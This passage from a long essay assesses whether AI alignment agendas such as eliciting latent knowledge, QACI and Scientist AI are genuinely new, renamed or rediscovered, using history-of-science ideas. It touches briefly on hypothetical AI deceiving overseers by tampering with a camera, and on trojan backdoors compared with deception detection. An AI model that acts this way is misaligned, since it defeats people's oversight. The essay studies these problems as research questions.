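Even a narrowly drawn agenda has parts of different ages. The 2024 reviewers recorded which of a standard set of alignment problems each agenda might help with. Five of the 15 theory entries list "Value is fragile and hard to specify", and Yudkowsky wrote an essay called "Value is Fragile" in 2009. If we judged these five by that problem alone, none would be new. But one of them tries to define a goal in pure mathematics and another studies game theory, so they have little in common beyond the problem.

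For this reason it helps to judge three parts of an agenda separately: the problem it is meant to solve, the approach it proposes, and the machinery, or formal and technical tools, it uses. The approach and the machinery can be hard to tell apart. A practical test is whether the approach would survive replacing the tool. If Kosoy found a better way than imprecise probabilities to handle hypotheses that leave out the truth, she could still try to prove guarantees about learning agents, so the probabilities are machinery and the plan to prove guarantees is the approach. The test works less well for computational mechanics, where the plan begins with the tool. The 2024 reviewers summarise its first step as "apply the theory to SOTA AI", meaning the most advanced current systems.

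There is some evidence that people who give a single verdict on novelty are mostly thinking about one part of the work. In *AlphaIdeaBench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) score research proposals separately for novelty of problem, method, scenario and insight, and their rules don't count renaming a known device as a new method. To check their scores, they had a language model pick out remarks on each kind of novelty from reviewers' comments on 600 machine-learning papers. The reviewers discussed the novelty of the method for 574 papers, but the novelty of the problem for only 297. An agenda that applies old tools to a new problem might therefore get less credit than it deserves.

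Dividing an idea into parts also makes earlier versions of it easier to find. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, built a system that searches for related papers and then assesses whether an idea is new. They tested it on 58 ideas that were not new. The system classified about 90 per cent of them as not new when it ranked papers by how well they matched the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application, but only 14 per cent when it ranked papers by general relevance. The two rankings shared about eight of their top ten papers on average, so missing a few papers can apparently make an old idea look new.

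### Why one new part is too little

Before building the system, the paper's first two authors graded 51 ideas as novel, moderately novel or not novel, using a set of the most relevant papers for each. An AI tool had generated 46 of the ideas, and the other five came from conference submissions. The two judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

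Shahid and colleagues identify two sources of disagreement. The judges sometimes relied on their wider knowledge of the field, because the supplied papers were often not enough. They also disagreed about where "moderately novel" ends and "novel" begins, a difference of degree that the grades didn't define. Adding a middle grade for doubtful cases gives judges two boundaries to place instead of one.

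For a second round, the researchers removed the middle grade, told the judges to use only the supplied papers and gave them a fixed definition. The judges assessed 51 ideas, 17 of them from the first round, and agreed on 43, or 84 per cent. Chance would have produced about 51 per cent agreement, so kappa was (0.84 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or about 0.68.

The improvement is small, and it can't be attributed to any one change because three things changed at once, along with most of the ideas. In four of the eight disagreements, one judge had overlooked a detail in a paper, which no definition of novelty would prevent.

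Under this definition, an idea counts as novel if it differs from all the retrieved papers in at least one of three facets: purpose, mechanism or evaluation. It also counts if it combines these facets in a unique way or applies them in a new domain. The definition is very generous because, taken literally, it excludes an idea only if a single earlier paper already has the same purpose, mechanism and evaluation in the same domain.

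Suppose a field has ten known purposes, ten known mechanisms and ten known evaluations, giving 1,000 possible combinations. If its researchers have published 100 papers with one combination each, at least 900 combinations remain unpublished. Choosing one part of each kind at random would then produce a "novel" idea at least 90 per cent of the time. Tai's method would also count as novel if judges compared it only with a calculus textbook, because the textbook doesn't apply the trapezoidal rule to glucose readings.

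In practice the judges were stricter than the definition. Across both rounds they agreed on labels for 67 ideas and called 28 of them not novel, so they must have ignored some differences as too small to matter. That is sensible, but their labels then depended partly on a threshold that the definition doesn't state.

The opposite rule, that every part must be new, would disqualify almost every agenda, including any that uses established mathematics or addresses a familiar problem. Neither extreme is much use for comparing agendas. It is better to record the age of each part first and then decide how many new parts an agenda needs to count as new.

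### The origin record

An origin record sets out this information for one agenda. It begins with the first text and its year, and then has a column for each part:

| | Problem | Approach | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the first text proposes | | | |
| Earliest source in alignment, with year | | | |
| Earliest source outside alignment, with year | | | |
| Whether the authors knew each source, and the evidence | | | |
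| What remains after crediting these sources | | | |

The top row should come from the first text, not a later summary, because people often describe their early work in terms they only settled on afterwards. In the two rows on sources, quoting the matching passage is better than only citing it, because a second reader can then check the match. This would catch some of the oversights that led Shahid and her co-author to disagree. If a search finds nothing, the entry should be "none found", followed by the places searched, so that nobody mistakes an incomplete search for proof that the idea is new. A source from 2019 belongs in the record too, although it doesn't count as a root.

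The row on what the authors knew needs at least three answers: yes, no and unclear. A citation in the first text is good evidence for "yes", and a later statement that the authors hadn't seen the source is some evidence for "no". Most other cases are unclear.

The remainder comes last because it depends on everything above it. It may also include something that doesn't fit in any single column, such as the first use of an old tool on an old problem.

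## Testing whether an agenda is an older one renamed or reframed

An origin record can show that an agenda resembles an older source, but not whether the agenda's new terms add anything. A simple way to find out is to try describing the agenda without them.

### The translation test

The test has four steps:

1. Write out the agenda's central claims from its first text. Two to four sentences are usually enough.
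2. Rewrite each claim in the older vocabulary, using only terms that appear in the older source and keeping their original meaning.
3. Compare the two versions and list whatever the translation has lost.
4. For each loss, look for a theorem, experiment or prediction that depends on it and that nobody had under the older wording.

An agenda is a renaming if restating it in the older agenda's terms loses nothing, and a reframing if the restatement loses something that led to different work. Losing something that led to no different work, such as a vivid metaphor, matters little, although people should wait a few years before concluding that part of a young agenda won't lead to any.

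The restriction in the second step matters because anything can be paraphrased in older terms if enough definitions are added. General relativity can be put in Newton's vocabulary if we add a few pages of definitions, but those pages contain what the translation would otherwise lose. "Tai's model", by contrast, can be rewritten as "the trapezoidal rule applied to glucose readings" without any added definitions.

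The fourth step can be read strictly or generously. Suppose a catchy new name attracts people who then run an experiment that the older wording already allowed. On a strict reading this is still renaming, because the name was useful but the idea is the same. The strict reading seems better for judging ideas, though a funder might reasonably care more about what the name led to.

The test measures likeness only, so a translation without loss may also point to rediscovery.

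### Two names for one thing, and one name for two

Psychologists have had trouble with names for more than a century, because anyone who writes a questionnaire also names what it measures. The jangle fallacy is assuming that two things differ because their names differ, which in alignment makes an old agenda look new. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, which makes a new agenda look old.

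Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, searched for both fallacies automatically. They used a public collection of 4,452 personality items, such as "I enjoy thinking about things", grouped into 459 scales that each measure some trait. A language model turned every item and trait name into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They averaged the embeddings of each scale's items to represent its content. They could then compare any two scales separately by name and by content, on a measure that equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

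They set cut-offs for similarity by assuming that the collection measures between five and 100 distinct traits. With five equally common traits, about one pair of scales in five would measure the same trait, so they treated the least similar 80 per cent of pairs as different. With 100 equally common traits, it would be about one pair in 100, so they treated the most similar 1 per cent as identical. These cut-offs came to 0.37 and 0.64 for content, and 0.25 and 0.50 for names. A pair with name similarity above 0.50 and content similarity below 0.37 was a candidate jingle fallacy, and a pair with name similarity below 0.25 and content similarity above 0.64 was a candidate jangle fallacy.

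This produced 340 jingle candidates, where scales share a name but measure different things, and 164 jangle candidates, where scales with different names measure the same thing. For example, two questionnaires each have an "orderliness" scale, but one asks about leaving a mess and the other about disliking routine. A "conscientiousness" scale and an "organization" scale, meanwhile, share seven items.

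Wulff and Mata also tried regrouping the scales under fewer names. With 150 names, 136 jingle and 18 jangle candidates remained. With 68 names, the jangle candidates fell to 13 but the jingle candidates rose to 215. Deciding how broadly to group alignment agendas involves the same trade-off.

The totals depend on the cut-offs, which *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) criticises as largely arbitrary. Wulff and Mata had themselves called the cut-offs "arbitrary but principled" and found that the ratio of jingle to jangle candidates stayed similar under other criteria. A later software package, *semanticfa* (2026), screens for both fallacies by comparing the two similarities for each pair of scales.

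A bigger difficulty is that similar wording need not mean the same thing. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, give the example of stress, which researchers can measure by asking people how they feel or by testing their cortisol. The two measures are close in meaning but may differ in theory. *What are we really measuring?* adds that scales can appear related or unrelated just because of the words used in their items, and *Beyond redundancy* warns that researchers preoccupied with jangle fallacies tend to mistake real diversity for redundancy. For alignment, embeddings could suggest which pairs of agendas to compare, but somebody would still have to translate between them.

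### Polysemanticity, superposition and entanglement

The best-documented dispute over renaming in AI safety concerns interpretability. In 2023 Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, argued that interpretability researchers in AI safety had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several lines of work because they read too little from outside their own circle. He had co-written a survey of the field in which only four of 21 subsections drew substantially on their work.

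Casper's main example was a set of terms for cases where parts of a neural network don't correspond to recognisable concepts. Safety researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated features, such as cats and cars. They use *superposition* for the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Casper argued that machine-learning researchers had long studied much the same thing under the name *entanglement*, in which a network mixes information about different features across its neurons.

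His evidence consisted largely of dates. Bengio and colleagues had described entanglement in 2012, and the rough concept went back to at least 2007. In 2016, Arora and colleagues had called words with several senses "polysemous" and said that the words' embeddings were in "superposition". In 1989, Thorpe had studied how a system can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, under the name "distributed coding". Chris Olah and colleagues described neurons that detect unrelated features in a 2017 article, and called them polysemantic in 2020, when "entanglement" was the more standard word. Their 2020 article mentioned the entanglement literature once, without a citation.

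Casper also thought a 2022 paper made its technique look newer than it was. The technique makes the neurons in a layer compete, so that each responds to fewer things. Researchers had long used similar competition to reduce entanglement, and AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, included a form of it.

In the discussion, one reader replied that publishing on the same topic is "nowhere near the same" as doing the same technical work, which happens much less often than people think. The same reader said that re-presenting and even renaming ideas helps a field progress, and another thought Casper had made a straw man of the case for doing so. A third thought he had equated some ideas too strongly, especially in claiming that working out a network's mechanisms requires something like program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to meet a specification. This reader wrote that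 the claim might be true but was far from obvious, and that "renaming" was much too strong a word for it.

Casper replied that his complaint was more about confusion and redundant work than missing citations. He wrote that the different terms had confused and limited him personally, and that safety researchers were not using helpful methods from the entanglement literature for building more interpretable networks.

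The translation test separates polysemanticity from superposition, which Casper treated together. Suppose a network has two features, *a* and *b*, and two neurons with activity *x* = *a* + *b* and *y* = *a* − *b*. Both neurons respond to both features, so they are polysemantic, and "entangled" describes them just as well. But there is no superposition, because the two activities are enough to recover both features, as *a* = (*x* + *y*)/2 and *b* = (*x* − *y*)/2. Superposition occurs if the same two neurons carry three features. Many different combinations of feature values then produce the same activity, but the network can still usually distinguish the features if they seldom occur together.

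Replacing "polysemantic" with "entangled" loses little beyond the focus on single neurons, but replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" loses the claim that features outnumber neurons. It also loses the prediction that overlapping storage is worthwhile when features are rare, which researchers tested in small networks in 2022. Superposition is therefore more than a new name for entanglement, but distributed coding already included the idea of more concepts than dimensions. Casper's case that superposition isn't new would have been stronger if he had relied mainly on that comparison.

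Casper also described detecting deceptive AI as almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model through its training data and later triggers with a cue. A reader answered that deception depends on how a system reasons and need not produce wildly different behaviour when a cue appears. If so, recasting deception detection as trojan detection leaves out the harder cases, where there is no sharp change to look for. Casper's comparison holds up much better for a model that behaves well until it sees a particular signal.

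### How "mechanistic" came to mark a community

The term "mechanistic interpretability" is a jingle case, in which one name is used for different things. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses. The narrow technical use covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model, and the broad technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The narrow cultural use covers work from one community, and the broad cultural use covers all of interpretability.

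Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared in 2020, to distinguish his approach from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that the approach was new in computer vision. In 2021 its followers turned to language models, where another community had been analysing neurons, attention patterns and internal representations for years. That community had held a popular workshop since 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers' goals and methods in language models directly continued this existing field.

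As the mechanistic interpretability community grew, the technical boundary around its work became hard to defend. In a popular guide from 2022, Neel Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal activity to see how the output changes. Nanda counted this technique as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited for it, even though that paper used it. Researchers from the older community later began to adopt the label too, partly because it attracted students and grants.

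The translation test can therefore give different results for the same work. Mechanistic interpretability loses nearly everything when translated into the vocabulary of saliency, which has no terms for the steps inside a network, but it loses much less when translated into the vocabulary of the older language research. Some findings go beyond that research, such as induction heads, which are components that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and predict that it will continue in the same way. Earlier studies had mostly described components one at a time, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of them interact.

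Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older community, so they had a stake in who came first. But they credit the newcomers with the field's popularity, and their examples are specific enough for others to check.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge, which the sceptic of 2022 considered an old agenda, has two plausible predecessors. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the forecasts, and the system carries out a sequence they like. Some sequences would look good only because they replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor must have taken the tampering into account to forecast the picture, so it has information the people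 lack.

The proposal is to train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can only train it on questions whose answers they know, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. The two agree whenever people can see what is going on, but disagree in the cases that matter, when the video fools people.

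The older of the two predecessors goes back to de Blanc (2011), who described "ontological crises". An agent whose goal is defined in terms of its model of the world may replace that model with a better one in which the goal no longer has a clear meaning. Later writers called this problem ontology identification. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, made it concrete by asking for a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. As *ontology identification* explains, diamond can be defined precisely as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, but that doesn't settle how to recognise such atoms inside the agent's model. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* lists this difficulty as "unknown representation".

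In this vocabulary, Christiano and colleagues want to locate, inside the predictor's model, the fact that the diamond is in the vault. This restatement keeps much of their problem but omits the human simulator, because the older problem has no reporter that could pass every available check by imitating us. The addition of the human simulator led to different work, so much of the report consists of training strategies meant to favour the direct translator and counterexamples in which they produce the human simulator instead. Others have since taken up the problem, including EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models. A later discussion called *implications of automated ontology identification* addressed whether any method could solve a formal version of the problem while guaranteeing safety.

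"Ontology identification" may also be a jingle term. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that the term covers many different problems that need different methods. Eliciting latent knowledge is close to unknown representation but is much less related to what Arbital calls "unknown substrate", the worry that we might not know what diamonds are ultimately made of.

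The other predecessor is informed oversight, which Christiano described in 2016. An overseer has to evaluate an agent's work without knowing how the agent produced it. A plagiarised story, for instance, can look original even to an overseer who is cleverer than the agent. In these terms, the 2021 problem is how to give the overseer everything the predictor knows. Restating the problem this way loses less than comparing it with ontology identification. The main difference is that in the 2021 problem, the people watching the vault are less capable than the system they oversee.

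That makes the verdict fairly close. In favour of renaming, the same person wrote both statements for much the same purpose, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the report as "closely related to ontology identification". Christiano and colleagues also wrote that researchers had pointed out similar problems for ten years, and claimed only to discuss the problem, the possible approaches and the difficulties more precisely. In favour of reframing, the question of how to get one reporter and not the other is precise enough to test training methods against, and it had not been stated in either older vocabulary. Reframing seems the better label, although the sceptic was right that the underlying problem was old.

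| | Problem | Approach | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text, 2021 | Learn what a model knows but the camera doesn't show | Train a reporter and look for cases where it would fail | Neural networks, with networks of probabilities (Bayes nets) as a test case |
| Earliest source in alignment | Ontological crises, 2011; informed oversight, 2016 | Informed oversight, 2016 | None needed |
| Earliest source outside alignment | Quine's "radical translation" of an unknown language, 1960 (likeness only) | Proposing and breaking codes in cryptography | Bayes nets, 1980s |
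| Did the authors know it? | Yes for both alignment sources: the report links to de Blanc, and Christiano wrote the other. Unclear for Quine | Yes for informed oversight, unclear for cryptography | Yes |
| What remains | The reporter that imitates us | A series of strategies with counterexamples | Nothing |

### QACI

Tamsin Leake proposed question-answer counterfactual intervals, or QACI, in 2022. The aim is to give an AI system a purely mathematical goal that would stay safe however hard the system pursued it. Suppose a person receives a file containing a question and saves a file with an answer a day later. The definition locates both files within a mathematical model of the world, replaces the question with a different one and takes the answer file that would have resulted. The person can use an answer to request another interval with a new question, so one-day intervals can be chained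 into a very long period of reflection. Whatever the person finally settles on becomes the goal. The AI system only has to make good guesses about the result of this calculation, without running it in full.

Christiano had published something very similar in 2012, as a formal version of indirect normativity, the strategy of specifying how to find out what is valuable instead of writing down the values. He proposed using measurements of a person's brain to define how that person would respond in other situations. He then defined the goal as whatever that person would eventually write down in a setting with unlimited time and computing power. His AI system, too, could reason about the result without calculating it.

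Leake's central claims can be restated in Christiano's terms with little lost except how the definition identifies the person. Christiano needed a model of a brain, while Leake needs only two files and the history between them. Leake's approach raises technical questions that Christiano's did not, such as how to find a given file in a program that describes the universe and how to change it without disturbing everything else. Leake and a collaborator worked on these questions and published a much fuller set of formulas in 2023.

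Coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky described in 2004, is less closely related to QACI. It would have an AI system do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together. QACI instead starts from one person or a small group. They might decide during their reflection that humanity's extrapolated wishes should be the goal, in which case QACI would be a way of specifying the older proposal. Translating QACI into the terms of the 2004 proposal also loses the mathematics, since that proposal was in prose.

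The case for calling QACI a renaming of indirect normativity is that both proposals depend on the same assumption, that a person reflecting in strange imaginary circumstances would reach good conclusions. The case for calling it a reframing rests on its formulas. Each is partly right, because the problem and the approach are old but the method of locating the person is a real addition. However, one improved component is a weak reason to call the whole agenda new.

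The origin of the idea is less clear than its content. In her first text, Leake names another proposal as an inspiration, Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, in which an AI system works out mathematically who its user is and what that user wants. If Leake developed the rest independently of Christiano's version, the approach is a rediscovery. She also took part in Refine, the incubator meant to produce ideas unlike those already in the field, so even a programme with that aim may produce an idea that closely matches one from ten years earlier.

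| | Problem | Approach | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text, 2022 | Give AI a goal that stays safe under extreme optimisation | Define the goal as the outcome of a person's long reflection | Counterfactual changes to files located in a model of the world |
| Earliest source in alignment | Coherent extrapolated volition, 2004 | Coherent extrapolated volition, 2004, in prose; indirect normativity, 2012, in mathematics | Indirect normativity, 2012, with brain data in place of files |
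| Earliest source outside alignment | None found in the sources compared here | "Ideal observer" theories of ethics, 1950s | Solomonoff's weighting of hypotheses by simplicity, 1960s |
| Did the author know it? | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear for Christiano's version, yes for weighting by simplicity |
| What remains | Nothing | Long reflection built from short intervals | Locating and replacing the files |

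### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio described the idea behind Scientist AI in a May 2023 blog post, and he and his co-authors developed it in a 2025 paper. They want the benefits of very capable AI without building systems that pursue goals. Their proposed system combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the available data, with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both are meant to keep track of uncertainty, so that the system doesn't rely on just one theory when several fit the evidence. Besides helping with research, the system could act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI system's planned action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high.

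The general idea of a system that answers questions instead of acting is much older. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed "oracle AI" in 2012. That year Holden Karnofsky argued for "tool AI", which would work out the options and let a person choose, as Google Maps does with routes.

"A Scientist AI explains and predicts but does not act" is easy to restate in the vocabulary of oracle AI or tool AI. The oracle version leaves out the reason for expecting the system to be harmless, which is that it has no goals. Armstrong and his co-authors worried that an oracle might have goals of its own, so they spent much of their paper on ways to confine and control it. Bengio asks how to train a system that has none. Tool AI is closer because Karnofsky's tool also had no goals, but he described what such a system would do without explaining how to train one.

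Scientist AI is a reframing of tool AI, though it adds a good deal more to tool AI than QACI adds to indirect normativity. The old objections still apply. Anyone can turn a good question-answerer into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would work best and carrying out the answers, and a prediction can change what it predicts once people hear it. But Bengio adds a claim that the older versions lacked. If training approaches the correct probabilities, more computing power should make the system's answers more reliable and the guardrail safer. That claim may turn out to be false, but researchers can try to prove or test it.

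The agenda also uses GFlowNets, which Bengio's laboratory introduced in 2021 and which train a network to produce hypotheses in proportion to their probability. GFlowNets came from machine learning, not alignment, so this part of the agenda is an import, brought in by one of their inventors.

| | Problem | Approach | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text, 2023 | Get the benefits of capable AI without dangerous agents | Build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't act | Neural networks that approximate Bayesian inference |
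| Earliest source in alignment | Oracle AI and tool AI, both analysed in 2012 | The same | None needed |
| Earliest source outside alignment | None found in the sources compared here | Expert systems that only give advice, 1970s | Bayesian inference, 18th century; GFlowNets, 2021 |
| Did the author know it? | Unclear for the first text | Unclear for the first text | Yes |
| What remains | Nothing | The split into theories and inference, and a training target without goals | Using these tools to estimate harm |

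### Disguised papers and loosely stated agendas

Software can now do some of this checking when the older idea is in a published paper. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ClaimNov, a program that checks research proposals for novelty. It uses a language model to extract a proposal's main claims, usually two or three, and finds the most similar claims in earlier papers. It then rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (complete). A stronger model uses these ratings to assess whether any one paper already does substantially the same thing.

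Liu and colleagues disguised 95 recent machine-learning papers as 380 new proposals, one for each of four levels of disguise per paper. The first level changed "we did" to "we propose". The second changed all the vocabulary and sentence structure. The third gave the work a different motivation and removed the method's name. The fourth started from a different theoretical position, so that a hurried reader would think the proposal was unrelated work. The technical contribution stayed the same at every level, so all four count as renaming as the term is used here, including the third, which Liu and colleagues call reframing.

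ClaimNov caught 367 of the 380 disguises (97 per cent) when the original paper was hidden among up to 19 others, and rejected only 18 when the researchers removed the original. In a slightly larger set with 100 proposals at each of four levels, it caught 99, 97, 98 and 92. A simpler check that compared words caught 90 at the first level and none at the other three, so searching for an agenda's own terms is a poor way to find its predecessors.

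A novelty check that rejected everything would catch every copy, so Liu and colleagues also measured false alarms. They used 400 AI-generated ideas that had at least one contribution realised in later papers and none that their labelling model could find in earlier ones. ClaimNov rejected six of these (1.5 per cent). Rejecting a proposal whenever an earlier paper established its central claim is evidently much too strict. A version that did this caught all 380 disguises but also rejected 56.8 per cent of the later-realised ideas.

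The 1.5 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because some of the 400 ideas were not new. Human annotators examined 45 of them, including some chosen because they looked doubtful, and judged that earlier papers had already done 17. ClaimNov had rejected none of these. In another group, where the match to an earlier paper was looser than in the disguises, annotators judged that nine ideas had already been done and six were new. A version of ClaimNov caught one of the nine. When the same judge read the nearest abstracts without the breakdown into claims, it caught seven, but it also rejected three of the six judged new.

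Alignment agendas from online forums look more like these loose matches than like the disguised papers. Their claims may be spread over several posts, and some of the most important may never be stated plainly. The program in the test also had a short list that contained the right paper, while someone investigating an agenda has to find the source first, perhaps in an old blog post or a comment. The catch rate of 97 per cent on faithful disguises therefore can't be used to predict how many renamed agendas such a program would find. It is even less useful for reframed agendas, where part of the older idea has changed.

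People find such distinctions difficult too. Liu and colleagues asked two annotators to classify 100 pairs of papers in which a reviewer seemed to have disputed one paper's novelty by citing the other. The options included duplicates, substantial overlaps, small advances and complaints about the paper's presentation. The annotators agreed on only 52 pairs, and the researchers dropped the labels. Their material was easier to classify than most forum agendas, since every paper had an abstract and a reviewer had already pointed to the supposed predecessor. Publishing the translation along with the verdict would help, because anyone who disagrees could then say which loss the translator overlooked or overrated.

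## Testing for rediscovery, and how close an earlier idea must be

If one idea can be translated into another's terms without losing anything, the two match, but that doesn't show how the later one came about. Calling an agenda a rediscovery therefore requires a matching earlier source and some reason to think the agenda's authors didn't draw on it.

### Evidence for and against borrowing

A citation in the first text shows that the authors knew the source by the time they published, but not that they knew it when they had the idea, since many people search the literature only after finishing the work. Drafts and dated notes can show which came first, the idea or the discovery of the source. Alignment researchers leave many such records because they post so much unfinished work on public forums.

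A missing citation proves little about whether an author knew the source. Hull pointed out that authors sometimes have a motive for leaving a source out, but they can also do so innocently, through what Robert Merton named "obliteration by incorporation". Muller, in *A Mertonian Toolkit*, explains that a field can absorb an idea so thoroughly that people keep using and teaching it but stop citing whoever formulated it. An author who omits a source may never have heard of it, or may have learned its contents in a first-year lecture and assumed that everyone else had too. The omission is stronger evidence that the author didn't know the source if using it would have saved them work. For example, someone who spends ten pages proving a theorem they could have quoted probably didn't know about it.

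Acknowledgements and shared teachers can show how an idea might have travelled. *A Vital Rationalist*, a selection of Georges Canguilhem's writings on the history of science, recounts an 1858 dispute about who founded the theory of the reflex. A. L. Jeitteles, a professor of medicine at Olmütz, credited George Prochaska, who had written about reflexes in 1784, before the better-known Marshall Hall and Johannes Müller. Jeitteles allowed that Hall and Müller might not have read Prochaska. He raised the possibility, without investigating it, that they had heard of Prochaska's work through other scientists.

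A shared background can also lead researchers to the same idea without borrowing. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, stressed that scientists working far apart respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. Two students of one teacher may therefore reach the same answer because they started with the same problem and tools. Having the same teacher weakens a claim of independence but doesn't refute it.

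Authors' later statements about their own work are the most direct evidence, though authors have an interest in the answer. According to Merton, few scientists stay calm when they learn that one of their best contributions is "only" a rediscovery. He also had a rule of thumb that if a biography says its subject cared little about priority, it will probably show the subject fighting over priority a few pages later. One biographer called the surgeon W. S. Halsted indifferent to priority, then about twenty pages later quoted a letter in which Halsted wrote that he had anticipated all of a rival's work by five or six years. An author's statement that they had seen the earlier source is more credible than a denial, because it reduces the credit they can claim.

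Shared details are evidence of borrowing only if they are arbitrary. Emil Du Bois-Reymond criticized Prochaska for using the same example as Descartes, the involuntary closing of the eyelids. Canguilhem answers that Prochaska was an ophthalmologist and didn't need to learn about eyelids from Descartes.

How strongly a match suggests borrowing also depends on how often people reach the same idea separately. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton proposed in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, even those that only one person seems to have made. If so, a match would never be surprising and would hardly be evidence of borrowing. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, concludes only that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas people know will be big and less so for the rest. Few alignment agendas looked big when they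 began, so a close match is somewhat better evidence of borrowing than Merton's hypothesis would allow.

### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

A missing citation can mislead readers, as a case from interpretability shows. In December 2022, Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of what a neural network computes. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts had already been testing such explanations with causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple model correctly summarises the causes and effects inside a complicated one.

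Suppose someone thinks that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two, storing the sum, and then adding the third. For the input 1, 2, 4 it would store 3 and answer 7. Geiger and his colleagues would run the network on another input, such as 3, 5, 6, and insert the activity that supposedly stores 8 into the first run. If the explanation is right, the answer should change to 12. The Redwood researchers would instead insert activity from an input whose first two numbers also add up to 3, such as 0, 3, 9, and the answer should stay at 7. Both tests swap activity between runs, but the answer should change only in the first.

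In the discussion under Casper's 2023 essay on renaming, a reader suggested that causal scrubbing might be another case of duplicated effort or rediscovery. One of its developers replied that they had known the work of Geiger and his colleagues well before writing, considered their own method importantly different, and had apparently forgotten to cite the earlier work in the post. Anyone relying on the post's references would have wrongly recorded a rediscovery. The right label is still somewhat uncertain, because people can know a source without having taken their idea from it. Geiger and his co-authors have since described causal scrubbing, along with many other interpretability methods, in terms of causal abstraction, which suggests that the two approaches are at least closely related.

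Even if the work had been a duplicate, it might not have been a waste. Merton argued that nobody knows how many scientists have to attack a hard problem before one of them is likely to solve it, so a funder who pays for only one attempt may end up with no solution. He thought duplication might well be wasteful for routine problems. A second announcement can also reach people who missed the first. Independent repetition provides some confirmation too, although people have made the same mistakes independently. Causal scrubbing can't provide much such confirmation, because its developers already knew the other method.

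### How close is close enough

In 1967 Merton separated three degrees of resemblance between an earlier idea and a later one. In a full earlier discovery, the two ideas are the same in substance or could do the same job. In an *anticipation*, the earlier idea overlaps with the later one, but its author didn't draw the same implications from it. The weakest degree is an *adumbration*, in which the earlier author only vaguely foreshadowed the later idea and followed up almost none of what makes it useful.

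Merton's 1963 paper on multiple discovery lists more than a dozen people, among them Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein, who had already noticed that different people often make the same discovery independently and had stated the hypothesis that explains it. These are full earlier discoveries of the paper's own idea. Merton credits Francis Bacon, some 350 years earlier, with only "some of the principal ingredients", which sounds more like an anticipation.

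He used the word "adumbrationism" for the habit of searching old texts for any faint resemblance to a later idea and treating it as the same idea. Canguilhem mentions an extreme case, a 1776 book by Louis Dutens which claimed that Hippocrates knew about the circulation of the blood and that the ancients had the Copernican system. An adumbrationist can find a precedent for almost any theory, since a vague enough sentence will resemble it. Nobody could have picked out that sentence as a precedent without already knowing the later theory.

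Canguilhem went further than Merton and regarded the search for precursors as "an unmistakable symptom of incompetence", because he thought a concept gets its meaning from the system it belongs to. Aristarchus of Samos proposed in antiquity that the Earth goes round the Sun, but Canguilhem denied that this made him a precursor of Copernicus, who worked out a whole mathematical system and criticised earlier astronomers for lacking one.

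Historians of biology likewise often call Maupertuis a forerunner of Mendel, but Canguilhem insists that Mendel's problem was his own and that solving it needed a concept nobody had used before, the independent hereditary character. In the eighteenth century, Maupertuis calculated whether an abnormality could have recurred in a family by chance, and supposed that hereditary particles from both parents combine. Mendel crossed plants in large numbers to separate one character from another and count how often each returned. In Canguilhem's view, nobody should say that one researcher anticipated another without showing that both asked the same questions, for the same reasons, using the same guiding concepts, defined by the same systems.

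By Canguilhem's standard, hardly any agenda has a precursor, and even some that plainly reuse older work do not. His conditions suit his purpose, which was to understand past scientists in their own setting. The earlier author's reasons matter less for judging novelty, which depends on what the later text adds. His argument is also weaker for mathematics, which keeps its meaning fairly well when people use it in a new setting. The Babylonian astronomers who tracked Jupiter calculated an area for very different reasons from Tai's, but the formula is the same. His warning does matter for ideas in prose, because two sentences can look alike and answer different questions.

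Whatever standard a judge adopts, it should be the same for every candidate. In the reflex dispute, du Bois-Reymond answered Jeitteles by giving the credit to Descartes, which took it from Prochaska and protected Müller's standing. He dismissed Prochaska, who had written many pages about the reflection of sensations into movements, as someone who didn't know what he was doing. But part of his case for Descartes was the phrase "reflected spirits", which Descartes used once, about behaviour that isn't strictly a reflex.

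### Three thresholds

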